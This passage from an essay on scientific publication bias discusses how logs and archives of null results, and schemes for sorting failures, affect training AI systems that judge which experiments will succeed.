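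A complete log still reflects why people ran each experiment. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?* analyses 66,000 logged experiments, mostly on difficult reactions that chemists had sent for screening after their own first attempts failed. A model trained on that log could underrate conditions that usually work, because the log contains few easy cases. A log may also contain false failures. *Yield Smarter, Not Harder* points out that small errors in dispensing liquids can noticeably affect the results of miniature reactions, much as broken code can affect the results of a computational experiment.

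Archives of null results give researchers the weakest incentive to contribute. Researchers seldom write up null results for journals, and submitting them to an archive still takes some of that work for little reward. Training a judge on archived failures is also risky. In the running example, the literature contains 120 successes and 48 failures, so adding 432 failures from an archive would bring the success rate down to the true 20%. But most failures would then come from the archive and all the successes from papers, so a judge could learn to recognise the archive's writing style without learning which ideas work. Taking successes and failures from the same log, in the same format, is safer.

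### Sorting the failures

An archive is also less useful if it doesn't say why each study failed. Lee proposes three types of failure. Type A is a methodological failure, such as too small a sample. Type B is a sound experiment that found no effect. Type C is a failure where nobody can tell which of the two happened. Lee considers type B almost always worth publishing, and type A only when the mistake is common enough that a warning would help others.

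In a judge's training data, a type B failure can count as evidence against the idea. A type A failure is weak evidence about the idea, although it could help train a model that checks experimental plans. Many crashed runs would be type A, and a run with suspicious code might be type C. Lee predicts that models will forecast better from sorted failures than from unsorted ones, but hasn't tested this or shown that different people would sort the same failures the same way.

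Sorting only the failures would create a new bias. Suppose a log contains 20 successes and 80 failures, and a reviewer removes 40 of the failures as type A or C. The apparent success rate rises from 20% to 33%. Some of the 20 successes probably had flawed methods too, but the reviewer didn't check them. People are also likely to blame the method when an idea they like fails. Reviewers should check successes and failures by the same rules, ideally without seeing the result.

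Chauhan proposes a database of null results that AI systems can search. Each record would give the hypothesis, protocol, outcome, effect size, confidence interval and origin, with a link to any preregistered plan. Machine learning records should also include the code, the amount of tuning and the number of seeds, because a failure is hard to interpret without them. The format would be just as useful for successes, and using it for both would keep an AI judge from telling them apart by style.

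Chauhan also wants AI systems that do science to come with a card describing the literature they learned from. One entry would be null-result coverage, the share of recorded claims with a negative or null result, which is 8% in Chauhan's example. The card would make some gaps visible, but this number, like any count of published results, can't show how many failures are missing. It would be much more informative if reported with the number of studies that researchers started.

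Chauhan also proposes scoring an AI system as one minus the share of its supporting citations that point to retracted papers without a warning. Chauhan expects ordinary systems to score about 0.998 because retractions are rare, so the score would mainly be useful for disputed topics. It could reduce reliance on discredited successes, but it wouldn't uncover unpublished failures.

None of these proposals gives people much reason to contribute. Lee acknowledges not resolving questions about intellectual property, competition and extra work, and argues that researchers will stay under the same pressure unless hiring and promotion committees give credit for reporting failures. An AI company that runs thousands of automated experiments has good reason to keep records of its failures, because they can improve its own judge, but equally good reason not to share them. The most complete records may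 end up inside a few companies, while university researchers continue to train judges on published papers.
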